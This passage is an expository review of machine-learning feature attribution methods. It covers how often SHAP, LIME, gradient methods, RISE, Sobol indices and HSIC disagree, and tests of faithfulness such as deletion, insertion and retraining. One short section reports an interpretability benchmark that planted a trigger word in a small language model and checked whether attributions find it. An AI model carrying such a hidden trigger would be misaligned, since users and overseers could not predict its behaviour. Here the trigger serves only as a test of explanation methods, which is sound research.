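No replacement was best everywhere, but heatmaps that ranked water above the background did better throughout. The test favours these heatmaps because its formula counts predictions over the whole water area, so replacing a water patch with background lowers the score directly. The heatmaps leave out the hidden patch and measure only its effect on the surrounding water. The removal method also needed a special replacement, because when Schlegel and Hänsch first tried random noise, the network labelled the altered regions as water whatever they had shown before. They instead replaced water with the average background value and background with the average water value.

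## How much the methods disagree in practice

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 22 almost always run more than one attribution method on the same prediction and 21 have often seen the results conflict. The interviewees cared about which features came out on top, their order and the signs of their attributions, so the researchers based six measures of disagreement on these concerns.

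### Six yardsticks

Suppose two methods explain why a bank's model turned down an applicant:

| Feature | Method 1 | Method 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Past bankruptcies | −0.50 | −0.60 |
| Salary | +0.30 | −0.20 |
| Credit score | +0.20 | +0.40 |
| Loan size | −0.10 | −0.05 |
| Account age | +0.05 | +0.10 |

If we rank features by absolute score, the yardsticks give these results, using the top three features for the first four:

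| Yardstick | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k overlap (feature agreement) | top features that both lists share | 3/3 = 1 |
| Rank agreement | shared top features in the same position | 1/3 |
| Sign agreement | shared top features with the same sign | 2/3 |
| Signed rank agreement | shared top features with the same position and sign | 1/3 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | pairs of features in the same order | 8/10 = 0.8 |
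| Rank correlation | 1 − 6 × Σ(difference in rank)² / [d(d² − 1)] | 0.8 |

Top-k overlap doesn't detect the disagreement over salary, because it ignores order and sign. Rank agreement falls to zero if the fifth feature in one list moves to first place and the other four stay in order, because every feature then changes position. Sign agreement ignores order and requires signed scores, which Sobol indices and HSIC don't provide. Rank correlation and pairwise rank agreement ignore signs and penalise a swap between two trivial features as heavily as a swap near the top.

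None of the six accounts for the size of the scores. For example, in the four-patch model 0.3D + ABC, the Shapley and Banzhaf values have a rank correlation of −1, the lowest possible, although each patch's two scores differ by at most 0.083.

The agreement measures also have different chance levels. In a table with seven columns, any two top-five lists share at least three features, so top-5 overlap can't fall below 0.6. Two random rankings of those columns average 0.71 on top-5 overlap but only 1/7, or 0.14, on rank agreement. With 20 columns, their rank agreement averages 0.05.

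### Six methods on the same models

Krishna and colleagues compared KernelSHAP, LIME and four methods that use a network's gradients. The plain gradient is the rate at which the output changes when a feature changes slightly. SmoothGrad averages this gradient over noisy copies of the input. Gradient × input multiplies the plain gradient by the feature's value. Integrated gradients adds up each feature's effect along a path from a baseline to the input.

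The study used two tables of data. One describes 4,937 criminal defendants in seven columns, and the models predict whether COMPAS, a program that scores the risk of reoffending, rated each defendant as high or low risk. The other describes 1,000 German loan applicants in 20 columns. For each table, the study trained a logistic regression, a neural network, a random forest and a set of boosted trees. It also trained a recurrent neural network to sort news by topic and ran a pretrained image classifier, ResNet-18, on 1,449 photographs.

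On the COMPAS network, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for several defendants, meaning that features one method ranked high tended to be ranked low by the other. Sampling noise in the Shapley values can't explain this, because KernelSHAP used all 128 masks. The plain gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input with integrated gradients, but the methods in one pair didn't agree with those in the other.

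The methods disagreed more on the news classifier. For the top 11 words, about a quarter of an average text, rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. Krishna and colleagues read this as disagreement on over 90% of the top features. That overstates the disagreement, because a word that two methods rank one place apart counts as a complete mismatch. The plain gradient and gradient × input, for instance, shared 61% of their top words.

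For photographs, agreement between methods varied with what counted as a feature. LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 and a top-k overlap of 0.95 when they scored whole regions inside hand-drawn object outlines. The rank correlation between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, was 0.001. The two comparisons also used different methods, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from using pixels.

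Disagreement was stronger for the German loans than for COMPAS, and Krishna and colleagues suggest that this may be because the loan data has more columns. Adding columns lowers the rank agreement expected by chance, which explains part of the difference. Krishna and colleagues also found that disagreement for neural networks was similar to or stronger than for logistic regression, and propose that complex models are harder to explain consistently. But the methods disagreed about logistic regression too, even though its log-odds are a weighted sum of the features.

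### How people choose between conflicting explanations

In a separate online study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people five pairs of explanations each for the COMPAS network. Thirteen participants were graduate students or postdoctoral researchers, and twelve worked in industry. In 68% of their answers, participants judged that the explanations mostly or completely disagreed. The researchers had picked pairs with different levels of agreement, so this figure doesn't estimate how often conflicts occur.

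When participants saw a conflict, they chose KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the cases where it was an option, and gradient × input in only 7.0%. Their reasons often had little to do with the explanations themselves. About a third concerned the method in general, such as its theory or how recent it was, and another 23% were that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data. In 32% of cases people preferred the explanation that fitted their intuition, which is risky when the purpose is to find out whether a model behaves unexpectedly. One participant noticed that gradient × input gave weight only to age and race and took this as a possible sign of bias in the data, which a reader who rejected the explanation as implausible would have missed.

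Fourteen participants said they had encountered such conflicts in their own work. Seven relied on personal rules, such as choosing a favourite method. Five had no way of resolving the conflict, and two proposed measuring how faithfully each explanation described the model. The first two groups, twelve people in all, make up the 86% that Krishna and colleagues report in their introduction.

### Baselines in neural networks

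Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, repeated the COMPAS comparison and also found disagreement, but they attribute most of it to baselines. One of their simulated outcomes contains the sum X_1 + X_2, where X_1 averages 0 and X_2 averages 2. For a case with X_1 = 1 and X_2 = 2, a network that has learned the sum perfectly gives:

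| Method | X_1 | X_2 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient × input | 1 | 2 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline of averages | 1 | 0 |

One of the three methods ranks the features equally, one ranks X_2 first and one ranks X_1 first, although the features neither interact nor correlate. The plain gradient measures how sensitive the output is to each feature. The other two measure contributions, one relative to zero and the other relative to the average. The COMPAS results showed the same grouping, since the methods that measure sensitivity agreed with each other and so did the two that measure contributions.

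Koenen and Wright simulated outcomes that were sums of separate effects of 12 features, trained networks on the data 200 times, and correlated each feature's scores with its true effects across 1,000 test cases. Integrated gradients with a baseline of averages and methods that approximate Shapley values did well. Plain gradients did poorly, with correlations that varied widely around zero for continuous features. Most methods that measure contributions agreed when the features were rescaled to average zero, because a baseline of zero was then the same as a baseline of averages.

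Koenen and Wright conclude that their results contradict the disagreement problem, but they rely on correlation across cases, which can't detect the kind of conflict that Krishna and colleagues measured. Adding a constant to all of a feature's scores doesn't change this correlation. The scores X_2 and X_2 − 2 are perfectly correlated, yet they can put X_2 in different places in the ranking for a single person. An applicant who wants to know the main reason for a refusal needs the ranking in her own case. The simulations also had no correlated features or interactions, so they can't show how much these add to the effect of the baseline in real data.

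Plain gradients did much better at separating ten features that affected the outcome from ten that did not. They were nearly perfect for linear effects, even with little training data. A method can therefore be poor at estimating a feature's contribution to one prediction but good at detecting that the model uses the feature.

### Tree ensembles

The gradient methods don't work on decision trees, whose outputs change in jumps. *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (Ayad, Bonnier and colleagues, 2025) compared six methods that do, using random forests trained on four tables of medical and financial data. Three of the methods estimate Shapley values: KernelSHAP, Sampling SHAP and TreeSHAP, which uses the structure of the trees. The other three were Tree Interpreter, which follows a prediction down each tree and credits the features used along the path, and two local surrogate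 methods, one of them LIME.

On German loan data with 23 columns, the three SHAP methods picked the same ten top features, while LIME shared only six with them. Two random lists of ten would share about four. KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP put only seven of the ten features in the same positions, a rank agreement of 0.7. Both aim at Shapley values, so the differences must come from sampling noise or from how the two programs remove features. Rank agreement can therefore be this low without any conflict between definitions.

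High overlap between methods on the census income data is weak evidence of agreement, because the table has only 11 columns and any two lists of ten features must share at least nine. KernelSHAP and Sampling SHAP gave the same top ten in the same order, and Tree Interpreter matched TreeSHAP's top ten. Ayad and colleagues report that the remaining methods shared 90% of their top ten features, which is the minimum possible for two such lists.

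### Splitting the data into regions

If interactions and correlations cause disagreement, removing them should make the methods agree. Herbinger and colleagues tested this with GRANITE on the hourly bicycle rentals. The method splits the data with a small decision tree, chosen so that two explanations differ as little as possible within each region. They trained boosted trees, a neural network and a random forest, and measured how much of the original disagreement remained on test data. The ranges cover the three models:

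| Explanations compared | Up to 2 regions | Up to 4 | Up to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full and pure effects on single predictions | 26–30% | 10–12% | 3–4% |
| Full and pure effects on the model's error | 36–42% | 12–16% | 3–6% |
| Conditional and marginal rule, single predictions | 36–37% | 15–18% | 11–16% |
| Conditional and marginal rule, model's error | 21–26% | 6–10% | 2–5% |

Splitting into a few regions removed most of the disagreement in all three models. The percentages are relative to the disagreement before any splits, so they don't measure how far apart the explanations originally were.

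The regions can reveal patterns that a single global ranking would mix. When Herbinger and colleagues split the rentals by working day and time of day, no feature had much influence on the variance in the early morning. Later in the day, temperature mattered more than the year on non-working days and less on working days.

The splits also change what the scores explain. Within a region of working days, hidden features take their values from other working days, so the scores compare a prediction with the average for working days. "Working day" is constant there and scores zero even though the model uses it, so a reader has to look at the regions as well as the scores to see its role. The method works best when effects change abruptly, because smooth changes may require more regions than a reader can follow.

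These comparisons leave out RISE and HSIC. Three mainly cover LIME, SHAP, gradients and tree methods, and GRANITE compares versions of Sobol indices with one another. Their percentages therefore can't be applied to heatmaps from RISE, Sobol indices and HSIC for the same photograph. The small patch models show that such heatmaps can rank patches differently, but not how often they do so for real classifiers.

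### Repeating the same explanation

Two explanations can also differ because one of them is noisy, or because they describe different models. Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning*, separate these cases by changing one thing at a time:

| Model | Method | What a difference shows |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Same, run again | Sampling noise |
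| Same | Different | Disagreement between methods |
| Different | Same | Differences between models |

To measure noise, they explained each test case ten times and calculated the average Euclidean distance between the resulting lists of scores. For KernelSHAP on three tables, the distances were:

| Data | Features | 25 samples | 50 | 75 | 125 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry beans | 16 | 0.61 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
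| Breast cancer | 30 | 82,800 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Radar signals | 34 | 102,000 | 1,810 | 0.20 | 0.13 |

The outputs were probabilities, so distances in the thousands mean the scores were worthless. The likely reason is that KernelSHAP fits one coefficient per feature, so when there are fewer sampled masks than features, many different sets of coefficients fit the data equally well and the solution can vary widely. The bean data did not have this problem because even the lowest setting used more samples than there were features. Captum, the library Müller and colleagues used, sets KernelSHAP to 25 samples by default.

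LIME was steadier, with distances between 0.05 and 0.16 at 25 samples. The number of samples needed also varied between networks, even those trained on the same data. A sample count that works for one model may therefore be too low for its replacement.

Image methods have the same problem on a larger scale. In the convergence test by Fel and colleagues, maps made with 7,000 runs had a rank correlation with the final maps of 0.73 for RISE and 0.97 for total Sobol indices. If the final maps reused the masks from those 7,000 runs, two independent RISE maps would agree even less.

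Noise limits how closely two methods can appear to agree. Suppose two independent RISE maps correlated at 0.73 and two independent Sobol maps at 0.97. If the noise in the maps is independent and both methods were estimating exactly the same scores, a RISE map and a Sobol map would correlate at about √(0.73 × 0.97) = 0.84. An observed correlation of 0.84 would therefore not be evidence that the definitions conflict. Running each method twice with fresh masks is an easy way to find this limit before comparing methods, and using more masks will raise it.

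### Different models with the same predictions

Using more masks doesn't resolve disagreements between explanations of different models. Müller and colleagues trained 100 networks on each of three tabular datasets and 20 on news texts. The networks for each dataset received the same data in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. The researchers kept those with an accuracy within 5% of the best. These networks predicted almost indistinguishable probabilities, but their explanations often had different top features.

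The starting weights also affected which methods disagreed. For each network, Müller and colleagues ranked the ten pairs of methods from most to least similar. Under top-k overlap, the rankings for different networks had an average correlation of about 0.65. On the bean data, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad could be one of the most similar pairs for one network and one of the least similar for another. Rankings by Euclidean distance were more stable. The variation between networks weakens general claims about which methods agree when those claims are based on one network per dataset, as in the comparison by Krishna and colleagues.

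*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compares SHAP scores across models of different types. Thackshanaramana trained XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost (three programs for boosted trees), a random forest and a logistic regression on 24 datasets, with three random seeds each. The paper compares the models' SHAP scores in 93,510 pairs, using only the test cases for which all five models predicted the same class, about 68% on average.

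At least one of the top three features differed in 76.8% of the pairs, though a swap between nearly equal features in third and fourth place is enough to cause this. 8.0% of the pairs had no top-three feature in common, and 35.4% had a rank correlation below 0.5. The average correlation was 0.68 between two tree models and 0.42 between a tree model and the logistic regression.

"Same prediction" here means the same class. One model might give a defendant a 51% risk of reoffending and another 95%, and both would count as predicting "high risk". SHAP scores explain the underlying number, so some of the difference between them comes from the models' different risk estimates. The SHAP variant also differed between models. Thackshanaramana used TreeSHAP for the trees and KernelSHAP with 1,000 samples for the logistic regression. One dataset had 856 features, which left KernelSHAP few samples per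 coefficient. His check for sampling noise covered only TreeSHAP, which is deterministic.

He regards a second experiment as the central result. With the same training data, the rank correlation was exactly 1.000 between two XGBoost models with different seeds, and 0.369 between XGBoost and logistic regression. He concludes that the type of model causes the gap. But by default XGBoost uses every row and column for each tree, so changing the seed normally produces the same model. The perfect correlation probably shows only that the two XGBoost models were identical.

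A third experiment gives a fairer comparison:

| Models compared | Mean rank correlation | Pairs below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear and linear | 0.83 | 6.7% |
| Tree and tree | 0.72 | 10.0% |
| Neural and neural | 0.55 | 34.4% |
| Linear and tree | 0.53 | 40.1% |
| Neural and tree | 0.51 | 48.8% |
| Linear and neural | 0.51 | 46.9% |

Model type clearly matters for linear models and trees, but the explanations of two neural networks agreed only slightly more than those of a linear model and a tree. This fits Müller and colleagues' finding that a network's starting weights alone can change an explanation.

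Among 200 people in the census data for whom XGBoost and logistic regression predicted the same income class, the top three features in the two models' explanations differed in 99.5% of cases. The top features were usually marital status, relationship and occupation for XGBoost, and years of education, sex and age for logistic regression. An auditor looking for sex discrimination might therefore flag the second model and pass the first. Both explanations could be correct, because the models may use different information, and switching among these four attribution methods would not remove that difference.

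If several good models are available, an investigator can check how much an explanation depends on the choice of model. Thackshanaramana proposes averaging the rank correlations between all pairs of models for a given case. When the average for four models was above 0.7, a fifth model's explanation agreed with theirs 89.2% of the time, compared with 34.1% when the average was below 0.5. He set these thresholds from his own data, so they would need checking on other data. A high average also doesn't show that the shared explanation is faithful to any of the models.

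## Testing importance scores: deletion, insertion, retraining and planted features

Methods can agree with one another and still misdescribe the model, so researchers also test scores for faithfulness, meaning how well the scores reflect what the model does. Because nobody knows the correct scores for an ordinary neural network, most tests check something that should follow if the scores are good, such as whether removing the top-ranked features changes the output a lot.

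### Deletion and insertion

Petsiuk and colleagues introduced the two best-known tests together with RISE. The deletion test has four steps:

1. Rank the pixels of an image by their scores.
2. Replace the highest-ranked pixels with a constant colour, run the model and record the probability of the class in question.
3. Continue down the ranking until no original pixels remain.
4. Plot the probability against the fraction of pixels removed. The score is the area under this curve, and a low score is good because it means the probability fell early.

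The insertion test starts with all the pixels hidden and restores them in ranked order, from most to least important. A larger area under the curve is better. Both tests use only the order of the pixels, not the size of their scores.

The seven measures ranked the patches of the three-patch model, 1.2A + C(2B − 1), in two different orders. With so few patches, the mean of the four outputs can stand in for the area:

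| Ranking | Measures that produce it | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | Shapley, Banzhaf, RISE, first-order Sobol, HSIC | 0.55 | 1.15 |
| B, A, C | Shapley effect, total Sobol | 0.35 | 0.85 |

Total Sobol indices win on deletion and Shapley values win on insertion, although every score in the comparison is exact. The whole difference comes from the first step. Hiding B in the full image lowers the output from 2.2 to 0.2, while hiding A lowers it only to 1. Adding A to the empty image raises the output to 1.2, while adding B leaves it at 0. So the first removal measures a patch's full effect, and the first addition measures its pure effect. With more patches, later steps also matter, but Fel and colleagues note that the first few pixels largely determine both scores.

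Deleting B, then A, then C produces the same images as inserting C, then A, then B, but in the opposite order. A ranking's deletion score therefore equals the insertion score of the reversed ranking, as long as both tests hide pixels the same way. This means random rankings must get the same average score on both tests. In the three-patch model that average is 0.77, so both rankings in the table beat chance on both tests. Fel and colleagues measured random rankings for ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, and got 0.235 for deletion and 0.233 for insertion.

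### The comparison of HSIC, RISE, Sobol and KernelSHAP

Novello and colleagues ran both tests on 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. For ResNet50 they report:

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| HSIC, 1,536 masks | 0.105 | 0.481 |
| RISE | 0.114 | 0.554 |
| Total Sobol index | 0.121 | 0.370 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.185 | 0.480 |

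HSIC scores best on deletion and RISE scores best on insertion. KernelSHAP is last by a wide margin on deletion but level with HSIC on insertion. The error margins are 0.003 to 0.006 for deletion and about 0.01 for insertion, so RISE clearly leads on insertion, while the top three methods on deletion are fairly close.

Novello and colleagues attribute the reversal to the shape of the heatmaps. HSIC's maps single out a small region, and removing it makes the probability drop quickly. RISE's maps are more spread out, so an insertion test that follows them soon adds useful detail from elsewhere in the image. As evidence, they varied HSIC's grid on another classifier, MobileNetV2. Going from 6 by 6 patches to 10 by 10 improved the deletion score from 0.097 to 0.090 but worsened the insertion score from 0.402 to 0.340.

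The grid experiment shows that a single method can improve on one test while getting worse on the other. This trade-off depends on whether the top-ranked pixels come from one place or several, so "sharpness" is a slightly misleading name for the cause. Squaring a set of positive scores makes a heatmap look much sharper but doesn't change the order of the pixels, so both test scores stay the same.

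The explanation also doesn't carry over to every task. Novello and colleagues repeated the tests with YOLOv4, a network that finds and labels objects. On this task, HSIC had the worst deletion score (0.088, against 0.074 for a version of RISE and 0.070 for KernelSHAP) and the best insertion score (0.658, against 0.634 and 0.646). If HSIC's maps were always the sharp ones, it should have done better on deletion and worse on insertion.

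### Sobol and RISE change places

A year earlier, Fel and colleagues had compared Sobol indices with RISE on 2,000 ImageNet photographs. The deletion scores from the two papers are:

| Network | Sobol, both papers | RISE, Fel and colleagues | RISE, Novello and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.121 | 0.127 | 0.114 |
| VGG16 | 0.109 | 0.121 | 0.106 |
| EfficientNet | 0.104 | 0.119 | 0.113 |
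| MobileNetV2 | 0.107 | 0.114 | 0.115 |

Sobol indices beat RISE on deletion for all four networks in the 2021 paper but for only two in the 2022 paper, because the RISE scores changed. The Sobol scores are identical in both papers, for insertion as well as deletion. The papers used samples of different sizes, which would be very unlikely to produce the same eight scores to three decimal places, so the later paper probably reuses the earlier results.

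The comparison may not be quite like for like. Fel and colleagues used an 11 by 11 grid for their Sobol indices, while HSIC and RISE used 7 by 7 grids, and a finer grid lowers insertion scores. On MobileNetV2, HSIC scored 0.392 for insertion with the 7 by 7 grid, and the Sobol indices scored 0.331. With a 10 by 10 grid, HSIC scored 0.340, almost the same as the Sobol indices. The finer grid may therefore explain much of the Sobol indices' apparent weakness on insertion.

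Sampling noise can change a deletion score just as much. Fel and colleagues recalculated their Sobol maps for ResNet50 with fewer model runs. With 492 runs (four masks per list), the deletion score was 0.151. It fell to 0.121 at 2,460 runs and then stopped improving. This drop of 0.030 is more than three times the gap between HSIC and RISE.

Occlusion's ResNet50 result in the 2021 comparison looks like a mistake. It scored 0.350 for deletion, much worse than a random ranking's 0.235, and 0.154 for insertion, also worse than random. Reversing the ranking would swap the two scores, giving 0.154 for deletion and 0.350 for insertion, not far from Sobol's 0.121 and 0.370. Occlusion also did worse than random on both tests for VGG16 and MobileNetV2, though only slightly for MobileNetV2 on insertion. For EfficientNet it was worse than random on deletion but better on insertion, so the pattern is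 less clear. The paper's text says that occlusion scores each region by the model's prediction while that region is hidden, which would rank the most important regions last. The formula in the appendix contradicts the text and correctly uses the drop in the prediction.

Occlusion did very well on text. Fel and colleagues deleted up to 20 words from each of 1,000 film reviews and tracked the output of BERT, a language model they had trained to recognise favourable reviews. Occlusion scored 0.531, signed Sobol indices 0.598 and unsigned ones 0.662, where lower is better. Occlusion removes one word from an otherwise complete review, which is also how the deletion test begins. With the gentler masks, which delete about one word in twenty, the score for signed Sobol indices improved to 0.527. A deletion test therefore favours methods whose masks resemble its first steps.

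These comparisons date from 2021 and 2022 and used networks that were already several years old, so they don't establish which method is best today. Larger benchmarks have since made it seem less likely that any single method is best. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model* (Elangovan and Ting, 2026) describes one from 2024, LATEC, which applied 20 evaluation metrics to 17 attribution methods in 7,560 combinations. The metrics often conflicted, and the method rankings were unreliable. Another 2024 study found that the order of eight methods changed with the network, the dataset and the evaluation setting.

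### Images the model has never seen

When a deletion or insertion test covers part of an image with grey, the model may react to the grey patch itself as well as to the missing evidence, because its training data contained no such images. Explanation methods that hide patches have the same weakness. If a method and a test fill the hidden patches with the same colour, they can therefore share the same error and appear to confirm each other.

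Petsiuk and colleagues knew that hiding pixels can add false evidence. For example, a classifier may label an oval group of pixels on a plain canvas as a balloon. They therefore start the insertion test from a blurred copy of the photograph, which has no sharp outlines. For deletion, they replace pixels with a constant colour, because the aim is to "fool the classifier as quickly as possible" and a good classifier can often infer what a small blurred region contained.

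That aim fits poorly with a test of faithfulness, since the quickest way to fool a classifier may be to create a misleading shape. The different starting points also make scores hard to compare across papers. RISE scored 0.727 for insertion on ResNet50 in its original paper, where the test began with a blurred image, and 0.554 in the comparison by Novello and colleagues, where it began with a constant image.

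Fel et al. and Novello et al. both trust deletion more than insertion because the early steps of deletion, which matter most, stay close to the real photograph. This is a good reason to prefer deletion when asking what would happen to a prediction if part of the image disappeared. It is a less convincing reason for preferring it in general, because that amounts to choosing full effects over pure ones.

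A third test, μFidelity, repeatedly hides a random 20% of the features, so the altered images all stay at a moderate distance from the original photograph. It calculates the correlation between the drop in the output and the sum of the hidden features' scores, so the size of the scores now matters as well as their order. In the three-patch model, hiding one patch at a time lowers the output by 1.2, 2 and 1. The correlation with these drops is 0.97 for total Sobol indices and 0.53 for Shapley values.

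On ResNet50, Novello and colleagues measured 0.230 for Sobol indices, 0.187 for HSIC with 1,536 masks, 0.182 for RISE and 0.104 for KernelSHAP. Each figure has an error margin of about 0.034, which is too wide to separate HSIC from RISE. The low values also show that a sum of separate scores predicts little of the model's behaviour when many patches are removed together.

### Retraining the model

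Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR ("remove and retrain") in 2019 to address the problem that the model has never seen images with holes. The procedure ranks the pixels of every training and test image, replaces a fixed share of pixels in each, highest-ranked first, with a constant, and trains a new network on the altered training images. If the new network is much less accurate, the ranking found informative pixels. Removing random pixels gives a baseline.

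Elangovan and Ting report that many popular methods were no better than random and that the methods' ranking varied with the dataset.

ROAR solves the problem of unfamiliar images, but it measures how much information about the correct answer remains in the data, whereas an attribution method is supposed to describe one particular model. For example, the model with two identical features, x1 and x2, outputs x1 and ignores x2, so a faithful ranking puts x1 first. If we remove x1 and retrain, the new model uses x2 instead and is just as accurate. Removing x2 doesn't affect accuracy either, so the test can't distinguish the right ranking from the wrong one. Similarly, if we remove the goldfish's head from photographs and retrain, the network can learn to recognise the tail.

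The shape or position of the holes can also reveal the class. Suppose a method always removes the top left corner from photographs of cats and the top right corner from photographs of dogs. The new network can then tell cats from dogs by the position of the hole, so its accuracy stays high however informative the corners were, and the method looks useless. A precise heatmap is especially vulnerable, because removing the pixels it highlights leaves a hole in the shape of the object.

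Rong and colleagues addressed this leak in 2022 with ROAD ("remove and debias"). It fills each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, which makes the outline of the hole harder to detect. It then runs the original network without retraining, so the test again evaluates the model being explained and takes much less computation. But the filling is a removal rule, roughly a conditional one, so the result again depends on what replaces a hidden feature.

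Computing time is a particular obstacle to using ROAR with the black-box methods, because ROAR requires a heatmap for every training image, and ImageNet has about 1.3 million. At the speeds Novello and colleagues report for ResNet50, explaining them all on one graphics processor would take roughly 25 days with HSIC and 125 days with RISE, before any retraining.

### Planting a feature

The most direct way to test an explanation is to build a case where the answer is known. Yilun Zhou and colleagues showed in 2022 how to do this with real data. The experimenter reassigns the labels so that the original images can't predict them, then adds a signal that can, such as a watermark. If a coin toss decides between two labels, no model can do better than 50% on new images without the watermark. A network that reaches 95% with the watermark must be using it, so a faithful heatmap should highlight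 the watermark.

High accuracy proves that the network uses the watermark, but the correct importance score for an image still depends on how patches are removed. Suppose images with one label have a watermark in the corner and images with the other label have none. For an image without the watermark, the network's evidence is the empty corner. Covering that corner with a plain colour leaves it looking empty, so any method that hides patches this way will give it almost no importance.

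The result of a planted-feature test also depends on the importance measure. Novello and colleagues built a function of three inputs that equals 1 when the first input is low and exactly one of the other two is high (an exclusive-or), and 0 otherwise. All three inputs matter, but with 10,000 samples, HSIC was about 0.018 for the first input and less than 0.00001 for each of the others. HSIC would fail a planted-feature test of this kind even with unlimited samples. The interaction score for the pair detected them, provided that the kernel allowed HSIC to be split into separate terms. With an ordinary Gaussian kernel, the interaction scores between the first input and the other two were negative, which makes no sense for a measure of dependence.

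### Networks built by hand

A trained network may not have learned the rule that the experimenter had in mind. Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, avoid this by setting the network's weights by hand so that it follows a given formula exactly. Each network isolates one kind of behaviour, much as a unit test checks one function of a program. The collection covers tables, images and text. Its experiments on tables include KernelSHAP and Shapley sampling, which also estimates Shapley values, by averaging marginal contributions over random orders. They don't include RISE, Sobol indices or HSIC.

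For each network, Lee and colleagues calculated the correct scores and measured the mean squared error of each method over 1,000 cases. Three of the networks give a good picture of the results:

| Method | Weighted sum | Cancelling features | Interacting features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.000 | 0.055 | 0.073 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.000 | 0.470 | 0.128 |

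All three methods are perfect on a weighted sum, where every reasonable definition of the correct answer gives the same result. On the other two networks, the correct answer depends on the definition. Lee and colleagues define it by resetting features to a baseline of zero, in a fixed order when two features interact.

Suppose a credit model outputs an applicant's salary if they are young and three times their salary if they are old. For an old applicant with a salary of 1, the output is 3. The benchmark's rule assigns 3 to salary and 0 to age, because age has no effect when salary is zero. The Shapley values are 2 for salary and 1 for age, because they average over both orders of adding the two features. Exact Shapley values therefore have an error on this test by definition, so the 0.073 in the table is not evidence of a fault.

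For the cancelling features, the benchmark uses the opposite order. Suppose one feature adds 1 to the output and another cancels that contribution. The correct scores are +1 and −1, and the Shapley values are +0.5 and −0.5. Integrated gradients gives both features zero, because the hand-built network has no gradient left once they cancel. Exact Shapley values are off by half as much as integrated gradients, so their squared error should be a quarter of 0.175, or 0.044. The measured error of 0.055 is close, and sampling noise can explain the difference.

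KernelSHAP's error of 0.470 has a different cause, because KernelSHAP and Shapley sampling estimate the same values. KernelSHAP fits a linear formula, which gives the exact Shapley values when the regression includes all masks, however nonlinear the model is. A shortage of masks is therefore a more likely explanation than the one Lee and colleagues give, that the linear formula can't follow a nonlinear model. The network has 20 input features, and the benchmark runs KernelSHAP through Captum with the default of only 25 samples.

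The benchmark is more reliable when the correct score is zero under any definition. One hand-built network has features that add the same amount to the raw score of every class, so they can't affect the probabilities. Captum's version of DeepLIFT, a gradient-based method, gave these features large scores, with an error of 62.9. Lee and colleagues traced the problem to a normalisation step that the software applied in the wrong place. When they explained the raw scores and applied the step as the method's inventors had recommended, the error fell to zero.

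### Planted shapes and trigger words

Lee and colleagues also trained networks to recognise shapes on textured backgrounds. For a convolutional network, the traditional design for image classifiers, three gradient-based methods put 94% to 96% of their scores on the shape when every shape appeared equally often on every background. The share fell to between 50% and 53% when certain shapes usually appeared on certain backgrounds. This lower share is probably more accurate than a high one would be, since the network could now use the background as a clue.

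For a vision transformer, a newer design that compares distant parts of an image directly, only 68% to 71% of the scores fell on the shape even with balanced backgrounds. The network may have used the background anyway, or the methods may have put the scores in the wrong place. The experimenters trained this network instead of building it by hand, so they can't tell which from this test.

The same uncertainty affects their test on text. They trained a small version of Meta's language model Llama to give a fixed one-character reply whenever a prompt contained the word "Bumfuzzle". One version still answered other prompts normally, while a second version had lost much of its general ability. Both versions gave the fixed reply every time. The researchers then measured how much of the positive attribution fell on the trigger word, where 1 is ideal:

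| Method | General ability kept | General ability reduced |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding one token at a time | 0.078 | 1.000 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.057 | 0.669 |
| LIME | 0.018 | 0.367 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.013 | 0.135 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.006 | 0.040 |

The methods come out in the same order for both versions, which is encouraging. But the scores for the first version are close to zero, even though the trigger always works. Planting a trigger guarantees that the model reacts to it, but other words in the prompt may also have made the reply more or less likely. Shapley sampling was so slow that the researchers ran it on 100 prompts instead of 1,000.

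### Randomising the model

An explanation of a model should change if the model does. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested this by replacing a network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer, and checking whether the heatmap changed. A second test compares the heatmaps with those of a network trained on random labels. The best-known result, as summarised by Elangovan and Ting, is that some methods, such as guided backpropagation, mostly trace the edges in a photograph regardless of what the network has learned. These methods' heatmaps look convincing because people expect the evidence to be at an object's edges.

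Fel and colleagues ran the weight test on total Sobol indices with the Inception V3 network, starting from the layers nearest the output. The heatmaps changed as the weights did, so the method passed. Passing is weak evidence for the method, because Sobol indices depend only on the model's outputs for masked images. If randomising the weights scrambles those outputs, the heatmap will almost certainly change too. Even a method that reversed the sign of every Shapley value would pass. RISE, HSIC and KernelSHAP also depend only on these outputs, so passing is weak evidence for them too.

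In other tests, heatmaps should do the opposite and stay the same when the model barely changes. Elangovan and Ting trained three networks to diagnose chest X-rays and compared heatmaps from before and after a final phase of training. They used only the 2,430 X-rays that all three networks classified correctly both times. With a gradient method called LayerCAM, the highlighted areas overlapped most for InceptionV3, at 0.777 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.699 for DenseNet201. With Grad-CAM++, another gradient method, DenseNet201 had more overlap than InceptionV3, at 0.690 against 0.643.

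They conclude that stability depends on both the model and the method, so a claim about a model's stability has to name the method. Their experiment supports this for the two methods and three networks they tested. A stable method is not necessarily faithful to the model. A method that highlights the centre of every X-ray would have a perfect overlap of 1 but would fail Adebayo's test.

### The pointing game

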